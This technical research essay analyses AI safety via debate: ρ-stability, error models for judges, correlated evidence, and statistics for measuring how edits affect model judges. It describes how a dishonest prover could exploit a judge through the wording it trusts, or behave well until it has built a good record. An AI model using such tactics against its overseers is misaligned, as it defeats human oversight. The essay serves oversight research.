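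Irving starts from a debate procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. These questions may be unknown, and the judge's answers to them can be as wrong as possible.

To tolerate these errors, he lets one debater change some of the judge's answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that marks some questions, and may replace the judge's answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

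This protects safety because Bob can use his power to correct the judge. Suppose Alice's statement is false, but the judge's mistakes would let her win. If those mistakes cover at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions and restore the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if the judge had made no mistakes. If the judge is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions, Bob can't correct every mistake, and a false statement may win.

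Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, which reduces the protocol's usefulness. Irving states that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. A larger ε protects against a worse judge but means Alice can defend fewer true statements.

This requirement can be much stricter than ρ-stability. Suppose μ gives equal weight to every leaf of a single debate. In a true three-level tree of ten-part conjunctions, Bob can defeat Alice by rewriting one leaf in 1,000. If each conjunction is instead a vote of 30 studies, 20 of which support the claim, each split has ρ = 4, as before. Bob then needs to overturn five of the 20 true subclaims at the top, five of the 20 below each of those, and five of the 20 leaves below each of those. That takes 125 of the 27,000 leaves, or 0.46 per cent, so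 Alice loses if ε is 1 per cent. She would do better with a single vote in which 66 of 99 papers support her, because Bob would have to rewrite 17 of them, or 17 per cent.

An estimator has to spread its errors over many subclaims to overturn the vote, but Bob can be wrong with certainty about the few answers that matter most, as long as he leaves enough of the others alone.

Wei Dai raised a more pessimistic possibility in the comments. Suppose the judge can say whether any given program halts, the debate is about one program, and μ is uniform over all programs. The questions that bear on this program may be such a small fraction of the total that Bob can rewrite all of them. Alice could then win only if she could prove her claim without the judge. How far this applies to ordinary debates depends on the choice of μ, which Irving leaves open.

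The classifier would also be far too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to mark each question as it comes up. The protocol resets Cliff after every question, so he can't adjust his answers to the debate so far. It also tests him on questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy before the debate began. Irving would prefer to build the classifier gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how to do this when different branches can lead to overlapping questions for the judge. He also has no result for debaters with limited computing power, although he expects that something similar may hold.

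Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model of human error too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and a manipulator can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. The ε-fraction assumption covers such mistakes only if the total stays below ε in the actual debate, including whatever the debaters do to the judge.

### Evidence that fails together

Independent lines of evidence seem to protect against isolated mistakes. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such evidence can make an argument stable. They called a decomposition s-supported if each subclaim had s independent pieces of supporting evidence, each with a small chance of being wrong. In Theorem 8.3, they obtained a stable argument by taking a majority vote over the evidence for each subclaim.

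The theorem relied on how quickly independent errors cancel out. If each piece of evidence is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. The authors warned that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles" and that users of the theorem would have to establish it by other means. This is because the oracle in the model returns one fixed bit for each piece of evidence, and a single list of bits can't show whether the errors in it tend to occur together.

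The July 2026 version contains neither s-supportedness nor the theorem. In its old form, the theorem would not hold under the new definition of stability, because it used extra evidence to make a subclaim more reliable than any one piece of evidence for it, which would require a ρ below 1. Extra evidence can now raise ρ. For example, a conjunction of ten true subclaims has ρ = 10. If each subclaim has 99 pieces of evidence, all supporting it, an estimator has to reverse 50 of them to overturn the subclaim. Each vote then has a ρ of 99/50, or 1.98, and ρ for the whole argument rises to 19.8.

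The 2026 forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens to the 2025 theorem when independence fails. The post is unreviewed, and its author wrote that nobody who works on debate had checked it. Its example is a blind spot that all the evidence shares, such as 99 studies that rely on one mislabelled database. Suppose that 10 per cent of the time the blind spot makes every piece wrong at once, and otherwise every piece is right. Each piece has the same 10 per cent error rate as in the independent case, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But the majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many pieces there are.

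Much weaker connections also do damage. According to the post, a correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two pieces of evidence limits any number of them to the worth of 100 independent ones. The standard formula for the effective number of votes is

n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between any two of them. As n grows, this approaches 1/r, which is indeed 100 when r = 0.01. However, the post applies the figure to 100 pieces of evidence as well as ten billion, and 100 pieces are worth only about 50 independent ones. A thousand are worth about 91.

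Even this comparison makes correlated evidence look too good, because the formula concerns only the variance of the share of votes that are wrong. A majority vote fails when more than half are wrong at once, and variance alone doesn't determine how often that happens. With 100 independent votes that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, at least half are wrong less than once in 10^23 cases. For correlated votes, the post bounds the worst case with Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount. For a very large number of votes with error rate e, the bound is

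re(1 − e)/(re(1 − e) + (1/2 − e)²).

With e = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the majority can be wrong 0.56 per cent of the time. This happens if each vote has just over a 50 per cent chance of being wrong on 0.56 per cent of occasions, and about a 9.8 per cent chance on the rest. A majority of five independent votes would be wrong 0.86 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven 0.27 per cent. So in the worst case, the majority of even a very large number of votes with this small correlation is about as reliable as the majority of six independent votes, not 100.

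A partial blind spot can do more harm than the one the post describes as the worst case. If a random 50 of the 99 pieces fail together 19.8 per cent of the time, each piece is still wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong almost twice as often as before. The increase is the same factor of 1.98, so the corrected definition of ρ-stability already allows for an estimator who invents such a pattern.

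It does not allow for misleading evidence. Suppose the judge accepts all 99 studies and the estimator correctly predicts this, but the database is misleading and the claim is false. The combining rule then returns a wrong answer even though every answer below it is what the judge would say. Soundness relies on this never happening, so the independence of evidence matters for safety as well as usefulness. Dropping the theorem from the paper doesn't remove the problem for anyone who uses a majority vote over evidence as a stand-in for the truth.

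As a partial defence, the post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, and not relying on a vote when the worst-case failure rate is too high. The author notes that a patient prover could behave well until it had built up a good record.

### People who carry out a check incorrectly

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a setting with one language model and no opposing debater. A person reviews the model's claim by asking for details and checking them. In the debate proofs, human judgements define what is correct, and an algorithm does the verification. Here the truth of the claim is fixed in advance, and the person who verifies it may make mistakes.

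The paper's running example is a conference organiser who reviews a schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet; for example, a speaker's keynote and panel can't overlap. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random and compares the entries the model cites with the original records. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule and the review ends.

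Each round has two error bounds. One, q, is the largest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly. With 50 requirements, a schedule with one conflict passes a random check 98 per cent of the time, so q = 0.98. The other, c, is the smallest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim fails the round at least when the person makes no mistake and the check catches the conflict, so the probability that it passes is at most

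q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review keeps a score that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chosen limit on false acceptance. For a limit of 5 per cent, the score has to reach 20. If the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, because the chance of passing is at most q̄ and a failure sets the score to zero. It therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its replies to everything that has happened so far.

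A true claim has to survive every round until the score reaches the threshold. If that takes n rounds, the person has time for all of them, and the model replies adequately with probability at least a, then a true claim is accepted with probability at least (ac)^n. Usefulness therefore depends on a and c, and safety depends on q and c. Requiring more evidence makes a false acceptance less likely, but it gives the person more chances to make a mistake about a true claim.

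In the schedule example, weak checks have to be repeated many times, which gives the organiser more chances to make a mistake. If the organiser carries out 99 per cent of checks correctly, reaching a score of 20 takes 150 passed checks. Even if the model always replies adequately, the guaranteed probability that a correct schedule passes them all is only 0.99^150, or about 22 per cent. Checking each of the 50 requirements once would take a third as many checks.

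Stronger checks can make the method worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues give the example of verifying a matrix product. The person can multiply the matrices directly, which is exact if done correctly, or use Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. A wrong product passes Freivalds' check with probability at most 1/2. Zhang and colleagues set limits of 5 per cent for accepting a false claim and 10 per cent for rejecting a true one, and give both methods the same total effort.

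| Method | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least | Meets both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

These figures depend on how demanding each task is assumed to be. Direct multiplication meets both limits with a single check if its assumed mental load is halved. The experiments don't measure c, because they use a second language model in place of a person.

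The proof doesn't require errors in different rounds to be independent, but correlated errors can still lower c, because c has to hold after any history, including one with earlier mistakes that nobody noticed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the organiser has misunderstood how to read the timetable and will get every check wrong. For the first check, c can be 0.9. If the organiser gets that check wrong, they are certain to get the rest wrong too, so c must be zero for the later checks and the proof counts them as adding no evidence.

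The bound also has to hold for whatever reply the model has just given. If a misleadingly phrased reply makes the organiser misread the records more often, c has to be low enough to allow for the extra misreadings. The other conditions don't directly limit how much a debater's choice of words can affect the judge's reliability on a single question.

### The conditions side by side

In the table, "usefulness" means that true claims can win, and "safety" means that false claims can't win too often. Only ρ-stability matters for usefulness alone.

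| Condition | What may go wrong or change | What the condition limits | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-stability | The answers to subclaims, each wrong with probability at most ε | The chance of a wrong combined answer, to ρε | Usefulness |
| K-Lipschitz condition | The judge's probability of saying yes, on any or all questions | The change in the probability of the final answer, to K times the largest change on any question | Usefulness and safety |
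| ε-fraction assumption | The judge's answers to an unknown set of questions, in any direction | The share of questions in that set, to ε | Safety; usefulness also needs arguments that survive Bob's rewriting |
| s-supportedness (2025 version only) | The s pieces of evidence for a subclaim, each with a small chance of error | The dependence between their errors, to none | Usefulness and safety |
| Per-round error bounds | A check that misses a false claim, or a person who carries it out incorrectly | The chance of a miss, to q, and of a mistake by the person, to 1 − c | Safety for q; usefulness and safety for c |

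## Which measured edit effects correspond to which condition

An edit can test a condition only if it changes what the condition limits. A rewording doesn't change the truth of any subclaim, so it can't test ρ-stability, even if the judge accepts one wording and rejects the other.

Rewording a question tests whether the judge behaves like a useful oracle. The proofs let an oracle answer two wordings of the same question differently, but anyone who relies on a debate wants the answer to depend on the question's meaning.

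A reversal edit, such as changing 2.3 to 2.4 in the statement about the parsing library, makes a true subclaim false. If the judge is asked only whether that subclaim is true, the verdict should change, and a judge who still says yes has made a leaf error. If the judge must draw a conclusion from several subclaims, the verdict should change after some reversals and not others. The sets of subclaims whose reversal changes the verdict are the sensitive blocks, which determine ρ.

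### Telling rewordings from reversals

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked model judges whether an AI agent's recorded behaviour complied with a written safety policy, and then edited the policy. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" keeps a rule's meaning, while changing it to "should avoid" weakens the rule. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) mention companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas in contracts and laws.

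In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models as judges. They avoided paraphrases because a paraphrase can subtly change the meaning, especially when the judge has to apply a specific policy. Their mildest edit instead adds a random string of 64 characters to the judge's instructions. This is less likely to change the meaning, but it can't show whether a judge prefers one way of making a claim to another.

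Weng and colleagues kept paraphrases and had three annotators check them. The annotators compared each pair of policies on six points, including how binding the rule was, what it covered and which exceptions it allowed. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that none of the six points had changed, and 97 per cent of rewrites passed the first time.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, score the two kinds of edit separately. Their invariance score, S, measures how often the verdict stays the same after edits that should not change it. Their sensitivity score, R, measures how often the verdict changes after edits that should change it. They prove that neither score limits the other, by constructing a judge for every possible pair of values. For example, a judge who always says yes has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, so a judge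 can pass every rewording test without detecting any reversals.

Chen and colleagues sort edits by whether the correct verdict changes, but a test of ρ has to sort them by whether any subclaim changes. If a claim needs four of its five subclaims to be true and all five are, reversing one should not change the verdict. Chen and colleagues would therefore class this edit with paraphrases, while an experimenter testing ρ has to record it as a reversal that the combining rule absorbs.

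Weng and colleagues tested both a rewording of the policy and a real change of standard, but neither test measures ρ. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, each judge changed between 32 and 71 per cent of its verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. When they only reworded the policy, four smaller judges changed between 1.1 and 7.6 per cent of verdicts beyond their repeat baselines, and a larger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess. In both tests the judge answered a single question, which would be a leaf in a debate, and had no subclaims' answers to combine.

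Some edits are neither rewordings nor reversals. In *Jagged Judges*, edits that added no information, such as repeating the question or adding the random string, changed between 2 and 9 per cent of verdicts on average, depending on the judge. Telling the judge that three independent reviewers disagreed changed about 27 per cent of verdicts at the first attempt. This challenge adds a false claim. In prover-estimator debate, the judge sees only the leaf, so a challenge matters only if the prover can write it into the leaf.

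### How much leaf error the guarantees can absorb

A rewording that changes the judge's answer to a leaf can still make an honest prover lose its reward. The papers do not calculate this loss, because they define the judge's answer as correct, but a small change to the completeness proof is enough to calculate it.

Before the last round, the honest prover's average total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) − e_0, where e_0 is the estimator's error about the leaf. If the judge answers correctly, the prover then gains e_0 and ends with at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Now let the leaf be true, but let its wording make the judge reject it with probability λ. The estimator has given it a probability of 1 − e_0, and the prover has said that this is too low. The judge's answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, averages 1 − λ, so the prover's average gain in the last round is

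(1 − λ) − (1 − e_0) = e_0 − λ.

The prover's guaranteed average is therefore

1/ρ^(d+1) − λ.

The same holds for a false leaf that the judge accepts with probability λ. Nothing shrinks λ, because the stakes are highest in the last round. With ρ = 2.5 and three levels of splitting, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 0.0256, so a leaf error of 2.56 per cent is enough to eliminate the guarantee. A fourth level lowers this threshold to about 1 per cent, and a fifth to 0.4 per cent.

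A prover following the proof's strategy can lose the full λ because it always says the estimator's probability for a true statement is too low, even when that probability is 1. Against an estimator who is right about everything, the prover breaks even on every bet except the last, where it loses one unit whenever the judge wrongly rejects the leaf. A less rigid prover could avoid this loss by saying the estimator was about right.

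Leaf errors also weaken soundness. The soundness proof bounds the prover's gain in the last round by comparing the judge's answer with the correct one. If wording makes the judge accept a false leaf with probability λ′, the prover's average gain in that round can be up to λ′ higher than the proof allows. The ceiling on a prover's average reward becomes

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η + λ′,

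where η is the theorem's error term. A prover can also profit when the judge rejects a true leaf, by saying that the estimator's probability is too high. For soundness, λ′ therefore has to cover whichever of the two errors is more likely.

An honest prover's guaranteed reward stays above the ceiling for a prover who is right on a share f of questions only if

λ + λ′ + η < (1 − f)/ρ^(d+1).

With ρ = 2.5 and three levels, the three errors must total less than 1.28 per cent to separate honesty from being right half the time, and less than 0.26 per cent to separate it from being right 90 per cent of the time.

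A verdict shift measures the change in a judge's verdicts between wordings, while λ measures the judge's error on each wording. For the judge who accepted two wordings of a true statement 90 and 70 per cent of the time, the shift is 20 points, but λ is 10 per cent for one wording and 30 per cent for the other. A second judge who accepted both wordings 90 per cent of the time would show no wording effect but would still have a leaf error of 10 per cent, about four times the margin. Subtracting the repeat baseline is right for isolating the effect of wording but wrong for comparing the judge with the margin, because errors unrelated to wording weaken the guarantee just as much.

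The repeat baseline can reveal leaf errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. A judge who gives the wrong answer with probability m, independently each time, disagrees with itself with probability 2m(1 − m). This is never more than 2m, so the average error is at least half the repeat baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no excess changes after rewording, disagreed with itself 6.3 per cent of the time. If each case had one correct verdict and the runs were independent, its average error was at least 3.15 per cent, more than the 2.56 per cent margin. However, Weng and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous cases, and a debate is supposed to end in a question that is easier to answer.

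### Why the worst wording matters

In prover-estimator debate, the prover writes the wording, so averaging over many paraphrases can understate λ′ because it implicitly assumes the wording is picked at random. Suppose a false leaf has 20 wordings, and the judge accepts 19 of them 1 per cent of the time and the other one 30 per cent of the time. The average is 2.45 per cent, just inside the margin, but a dishonest prover who has learned which wording works can use it every time, which makes λ′ 30 per cent.

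An honest prover can also choose its words, and completeness only requires that one good strategy exists, so the relevant wording for λ is the one an honest prover would use. If the prover can predict the judge well, this may be the wording the judge accepts most reliably. Otherwise, the experimenter has to allow for a poor choice of wording here too.

In the last round of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the prover has to give the text of the leaf without seeing the rest of the debate. It therefore can't adapt the wording to the probability the estimator has just given, and has to use the same text however the debate reached that leaf. But it can still write every leaf in a style that the judge trusts too much.

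The estimator might defend itself by predicting the judge's mistakes. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner thought this defence would fail, since the prover could catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting itself. Suppose ρ = 2.5 and the judge accepts the false leaf 30 per cent of the time. An estimator that gives the leaf a probability of zero loses 0.3 on average when the judge answers, while one that gives it 0.3 loses nothing at that point. But if the claim above is false only because this leaf is, the second estimator's answers imply a 30 per cent probability that the claim is true. If it had given the claim a probability of zero, it loses 0.3/2.5, or 0.12, for the inconsistency.

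The estimator can avoid both losses by anticipating the wording from the start. If each claim on the path is false only because of the one below it, the estimator can give all of them, including the main claim, a probability of 0.3. The prover then gains nothing from any bet and collects only the initial reward, 0.0256, 30 per cent of the time. This is possible in principle because soundness lets the estimator choose its strategy after the prover has chosen one. The rise of λ′ in the ceiling is therefore a worst case. But the estimator limits its losses by giving a false claim a probability of 30 per cent, so its probabilities follow the judge's bias instead of the truth.

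### A claim that needs four of its five subclaims

Reversal edits can measure ρ, but reversing only one subclaim at a time can miss instability completely. Suppose a claim stands if at least four of its five subclaims hold, and all five are true. Reversing any one of them leaves four, so the claim still stands. An experimenter who tries all five single reversals sees no change and may conclude that the argument is perfectly stable, even though ρ is 2.5.

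Reversing any two subclaims leaves three, which is too few. The smallest sensitive blocks are therefore the ten possible pairs. Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs (2018), in *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity*, state the linear program for this quantity and its dual, and both are short enough here to solve by hand:

- Give each pair a weight of 1/4. Each subclaim belongs to four pairs, so the weights on the pairs that contain it add up to exactly 1, which is the limit. The ten weights add up to 2.5, so ρ is at least 2.5.
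- Give each subclaim a weight of 1/2. Every sensitive block contains at least two subclaims, so its weight is at least 1, as the dual requires. The five weights add up to 2.5, so ρ is at most 2.5.

Equal weights like those in the dual give an upper bound on ρ for any rule. If changing the result takes at least m reversals among q subclaims, a weight of 1/m on each subclaim shows that ρ is at most q/m. Li and colleagues use the same weighting to relate stability to a rule's robustness when a fixed share of its answers is corrupted.

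The weights on the pairs also tell the experimenter which errors to introduce. Reversing a random pair makes each subclaim wrong with probability 2/5, and always makes the combined answer wrong. Dividing 1 by 2/5 gives 2.5. Other patterns of reversal give lower ratios:

| Which subclaims the experimenter reverses | Chance that a given subclaim is wrong | Chance that the combined answer is wrong | Ratio |
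|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Each independently, with probability 10% | 10% | 8.1% | 0.81 |
| All five together | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Each independently, with probability 40% | 40% | 66.3% | 1.66 |
| Three at random | 60% | 100% | 1.67 |
| Two at random | 40% | 100% | 2.5 |

No rate of independent errors gives a ρ much above 1.66 here. Independent errors are the easiest to simulate, but an experimenter who used only these would underestimate ρ by about a third.

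Counting sensitive blocks that don't overlap can also underestimate ρ. Only two pairs can fit among five subclaims without sharing one, so this count, which complexity theorists call block sensitivity, would put ρ at 2. The gap can be much larger. Ambainis and colleagues use a construction based on networks, and a simple case of it is the claim that nobody in a group of 12 people knows all the others. Suppose no two of them know each other, so there are 66 true subclaims, one for each pair of people. To overturn the claim, an estimator has to reverse all 11 subclaims about one person. Any two of these sets share the subclaim about the two people concerned, so the block sensitivity is 1. But each subclaim belongs to only two of the 12 sets, so giving each set a weight of 1/2 shows that ρ is at least 6. Giving each subclaim a weight of 1/11 shows that ρ is no higher than 6.

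An estimator could also use random pairs to lower the prover's average reward when the judge is unreliable. Suppose every split in a three-level tree is a four-of-five claim with all its subclaims true, and the judge rejects each leaf 2.56 per cent of the time. The estimator reports that error rate for each leaf and makes the errors occur in random pairs. Each claim one level up is then wrong 6.4 per cent of the time, each claim at the next level 16 per cent, and the main claim 40 per cent. These figures are consistent with each other and with the judge, so the prover gains nothing on average from any bet. It gets only the initial reward, which it collects 60 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.0154 instead of 0.0256.

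In this tree, the prover loses at least λ/ρ however it bets, and the strategy in the proof may lose the full λ. If the judge rejects 6.4 per cent of true leaves, the estimator can give the true main claim a probability of zero while its estimates remain consistent with each other and with the judge, and the prover earns nothing under any betting strategy. If the error is between 2.56 and 6.4 per cent, the guarantee no longer holds for the proof's strategy, though a better betting strategy might still earn something.

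### Why the slope is the wrong statistic

An experimenter could also vary how likely the subclaims are to be true and plot how often the verdict is wrong. The slope of this curve is not a reliable estimate of ρ, because it can be far above or far below ρ. A steep curve looks like instability, since a small change in the evidence produces a large change in the verdict, but the curve can be steep even when ρ is small.

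In a majority vote over 101 true subclaims, an estimator has to reverse 51 of them to change the result, so ρ is 101/51, or about 1.98. If each subclaim is independently misjudged with probability 0.45, the majority is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and at 0.50 it is wrong 50 per cent of the time. The failure rate therefore rises by about 0.34 when the subclaim error rises by 0.05, a slope of nearly 7. Anyone who took this slope for ρ would conclude that the argument was more than three times as unstable as it is.

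The slope compares two situations that both contain many errors, whereas the definition of ρ-stability compares a situation with errors to one with none. With ρ = 1.98, stability allows the majority to be wrong up to 1.98 × 0.45, or 89 per cent of the time, at an error of 0.45, and the actual figure is 16 per cent. At an error of 0.50, it allows 99 per cent, and the actual figure is 50 per cent. On a graph of failure rate against subclaim error, ρ limits the slope of a line from the origin to any point on the curve, but not the steepness of the curve at that point.

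The gap between the slope and ρ grows with the number of subclaims. For a majority of 1,001 true subclaims, ρ is still just under 2, but the slope at 0.50 is about 25. In the four-of-five example, the slope instead understates ρ. When independent errors are rare, two seldom occur together, so the failure rate hardly rises at first. The curve's initial slope is zero, although ρ is 2.5.

The correct statistic follows directly from the definition. For any pattern of errors,

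ρ ≥ (chance that the combined answer is wrong)/(largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong).

For the 101 subclaims, independent errors give a lower bound of only 0.35 at an error rate of 0.45, and 1 at an error rate of 0.50. Reversing a random 51 of the subclaims gives 1/(51/101), or about 1.98, which is the true value. Each error pattern gives a valid lower bound, so the experimenter can keep the highest. Estimating the rates from a limited number of trials adds sampling error but doesn't change which ratio to measure.

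The denominator has to be the largest subclaim error, not the average. Suppose a debater lists five subclaims, but the claim depends on only one of them. If that one is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the others never are, the claim is also wrong 10 per cent of the time. Dividing by the largest subclaim error, 10 per cent, gives the correct bound of 1, whereas dividing by the average, 2 per cent, would give 5.

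The slope bears on the Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate. If the 101 answers come from a judge who answers at random, the Lipschitz constant K must be greater than the slope, which is nearly 7.

### When the judge combines the answers

In Brown-Cohen and Irving's version of the protocol, the experimenter has to discover the combining rule from the judge's behaviour. Three complications then arise.

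A real judge's conclusion is usually a probability rather than a yes or no. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026), a quantum complexity paper, defines fractional block sensitivity for rules whose output lies between 0 and 1. Each block counts in proportion to how far reversing its subclaims moves the output. In the dual, the weights on a block's subclaims must add up to at least the size of that change.

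A judge might accept a four-of-five claim 95 per cent of the time when all five subclaims hold, 85 per cent when four hold, 25 per cent when three hold, 10 per cent when two hold, and 5 per cent when one or none does. Starting from all five holding, reversing a pair lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.25, a change of 0.70. The same weights of 1/4 on the ten pairs now give 2.5 × 0.70, or 1.75. This is the exact value, because a weight of 0.35 on each subclaim meets the dual's requirement for every block. Single reversals change the probability by only 0.10 each, so an estimate based on them alone would be 0.5.

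This judge also rejects the claim 5 per cent of the time when every subclaim is true. No value of ρ covers a wrong conclusion from correct answers. If b is the chance of such a mistake, the completeness proof loses up to b/ρ^k in each round k before the judge's last answer. The total loss is at most

b(1/ρ + 1/ρ² + … + 1/ρ^d).

With ρ = 1.75 and three levels, the guarantee for a perfectly reliable judge would be about 0.107. A 5 per cent chance of a mistake at each combining step can reduce this by 0.054, about half. This calculation, like the one for λ, extends the published proof.

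If the experimenter rewords the subclaims and leaves them all true, any change in how often the judge rejects the main claim is a change in b. To find out whether wording also affects ρ, the experimenter has to repeat the reversals under each wording. For example, a judge might need two failures to reject a claim when the evidence sounds confident but only one when it sounds tentative, in which case the tentative wording would raise ρ from 2.5 to 5.

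Finally, a judge may not notice the reversal. Chen and colleagues asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When the judges kept 94.5 per cent of their verdicts after harmless edits, they changed only 31.9 per cent after edits that should have changed them. A judge like this could look very stable just because it missed the edits.

Suppose a judge applies the four-of-five rule perfectly but notices each reversal only 31.9 per cent of the time, independently. When the experimenter reverses a random pair of subclaims, the judge notices both reversals about 10 per cent of the time and rejects the claim only then. Dividing this rejection rate by the 40 per cent chance that the experimenter reversed a given subclaim gives about 0.25, a tenth of the true ρ. The denominator should be the chance that the judge's own answer to a given subclaim changed, which is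 about 13 per cent. This gives 0.8, a valid but weak lower bound on ρ.

In a better experiment, the experimenter tells the judge which subclaims hold and asks only for the conclusion, so the result doesn't depend on whether the judge notices a false subclaim. The experimenter can measure leaf error separately, by asking the judge about a false subclaim on its own and checking whether the judge notices that it is false.

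### From edit to condition to statistic

| Edit, and what the judge decides | What it tests | Statistic to report |
|---|---|---|
| The identical leaf, shown again | Whether the judge gives one answer per string | Repeat baseline; half of it is a lower bound on the average leaf error |
| A rewording of a leaf | Whether the judge answers the claim or the sentence; not ρ-stability | λ for an honest prover's wording and λ′ for the worst wording, compared with 1/ρ^(d+1) |
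| A reversal of a leaf | Whether the judge's answer to the leaf is correct | Chance of accepting the false version or rejecting the true one, compared with the same margin |
| Reversals of subclaims, combined by a fixed rule | ρ-stability | ρ from the linear program, with no judge involved |
| Reversals of subclaims, combined by the judge | ρ-stability | Increase in the chance of a wrong conclusion, divided by the largest subclaim error; highest value over all patterns, including pairs and larger sets |
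| A rewording of subclaims that all stay true, combined by the judge | Whether the combining step is right when every answer below it is | b, the chance of a wrong conclusion, for the worst wording |
| A shift in the judge's probabilities on many questions | The Lipschitz condition | Change in the final probability, divided by the largest change on any question |
| A challenge or new argument, or any edit to a transcript of the whole debate | No condition in the prover-estimator proof | Share of verdicts changed; this counts as leaf error only if the prover can put the same text in a leaf |

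## What a finite experiment can refute and what it can confirm

An argument is ρ-stable only if the bound holds for every joint distribution of errors at every split that the honest prover's debate might reach. An experimenter can therefore refute a claim of stability by finding one split and one pattern of errors that break the bound. An experimenter who finds none has learned much less, because the bound may still fail at a split or for a set of subclaims that nobody tested.

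With the linear program, the experimenter only has to check a finite list of sets at each split, but each new question has a new tree of splits.

### Testing one split

Four edits can refute the assertion that ρ is 2 for a claim that needs at least four of its five subclaims, when all five are true. An experimenter tells a judge which subclaims hold and asks for a conclusion, then reverses the answers for one pair of subclaims at a time, restoring them after each edit. The pairs are (1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (4, 5), and reversing any of them changes the conclusion. If the first three pairs each get a weight of 1/2 and the last gets a weight of 1, no subclaim's total exceeds 1 and the weights add up to 2.5, so ρ is at least 2.5. The experimenter doesn't need to know the judge's rule or test the other six pairs.

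Unchanged verdicts can also give an upper bound on ρ here, if they cover all the small sets. If none of the five single reversals changes the conclusion, then ρ is at most 2.5, by the equal weights used earlier. If the judge always draws the same conclusion from the same answers, these nine of the 31 possible edits determine ρ exactly.

The method soon requires trying a very large number of sets. To show in the same way that ρ is at most 2.5 for ten subclaims, an experimenter has to try all 175 sets of three or fewer. To show that ρ is at most 4 for a vote over 99 papers, the experimenter would have to try every set of up to 24 papers, about 10^23 sets in all.

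With a real judge, each result is also an estimate. The judge who accepts a four-of-five claim 95 per cent of the time when all five subclaims hold and 25 per cent of the time when three hold has a ρ of 1.75. If an experiment found exactly these rates in 100 runs without edits and 100 runs with a random pair of subclaims reversed, the 95 per cent lower limit on the change would be 62 percentage points. Dividing that by the 40 per cent chance that a given subclaim was reversed gives a lower limit of 1.55 on ρ, which refutes a claimed ρ of 1.5 but not one of 1.6.

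Reporting the worst of many sets exaggerates ρ. Suppose a judge rejects a claim 10 per cent of the time regardless of the subclaims' answers, and an experimenter tries each of the 31 sets 20 times. There is a 75 per cent chance that at least one set will show a rejection rate of 25 per cent or more. The experimenter can avoid this exaggeration by choosing the worst set from one batch of runs and measuring it again on a fresh batch.

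A refutation applies only to the split of the claim that the experimenter tested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover to find just one stable argument for its answer, so an unstable split may show only that the prover should have divided the claim differently.

### When something is known about the combining rule

If the experimenter knows the rule, the dual program gives an upper bound on ρ without any judge, even when nobody knows which subclaims are true. The experimenter can solve the program for every possible list of correct answers and take the largest result. For the four-of-five rule, the largest result is 4, which occurs when exactly four subclaims are true, so that losing any one would make the claim false. So ρ is at most 4 at every split that uses this rule. The program and its dual have the same value at every input (*Certification complexity of Boolean functions*,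 2026), so better weights can always close a gap between an upper and a lower bound.

A judge's rule is usually unknown, but partial knowledge of it can be enough to bound ρ from above. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, study how to find a certificate, a set of inputs whose values alone fix a function's output. Every sensitive block must contain a member of the certificate, because reversing a block that contains none couldn't change the output. Giving each member a weight of 1 therefore shows that ρ is at most the size of the certificate.

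Suppose a judge accepts a claim with ten true subclaims but relies on only three of them. In an older method by Dana Angluin, the experimenter marks one subclaim false and restores it only if the judge then rejects the claim. Doing this once for each subclaim leaves only the three that matter marked true, so ten queries show that ρ is at most 3.

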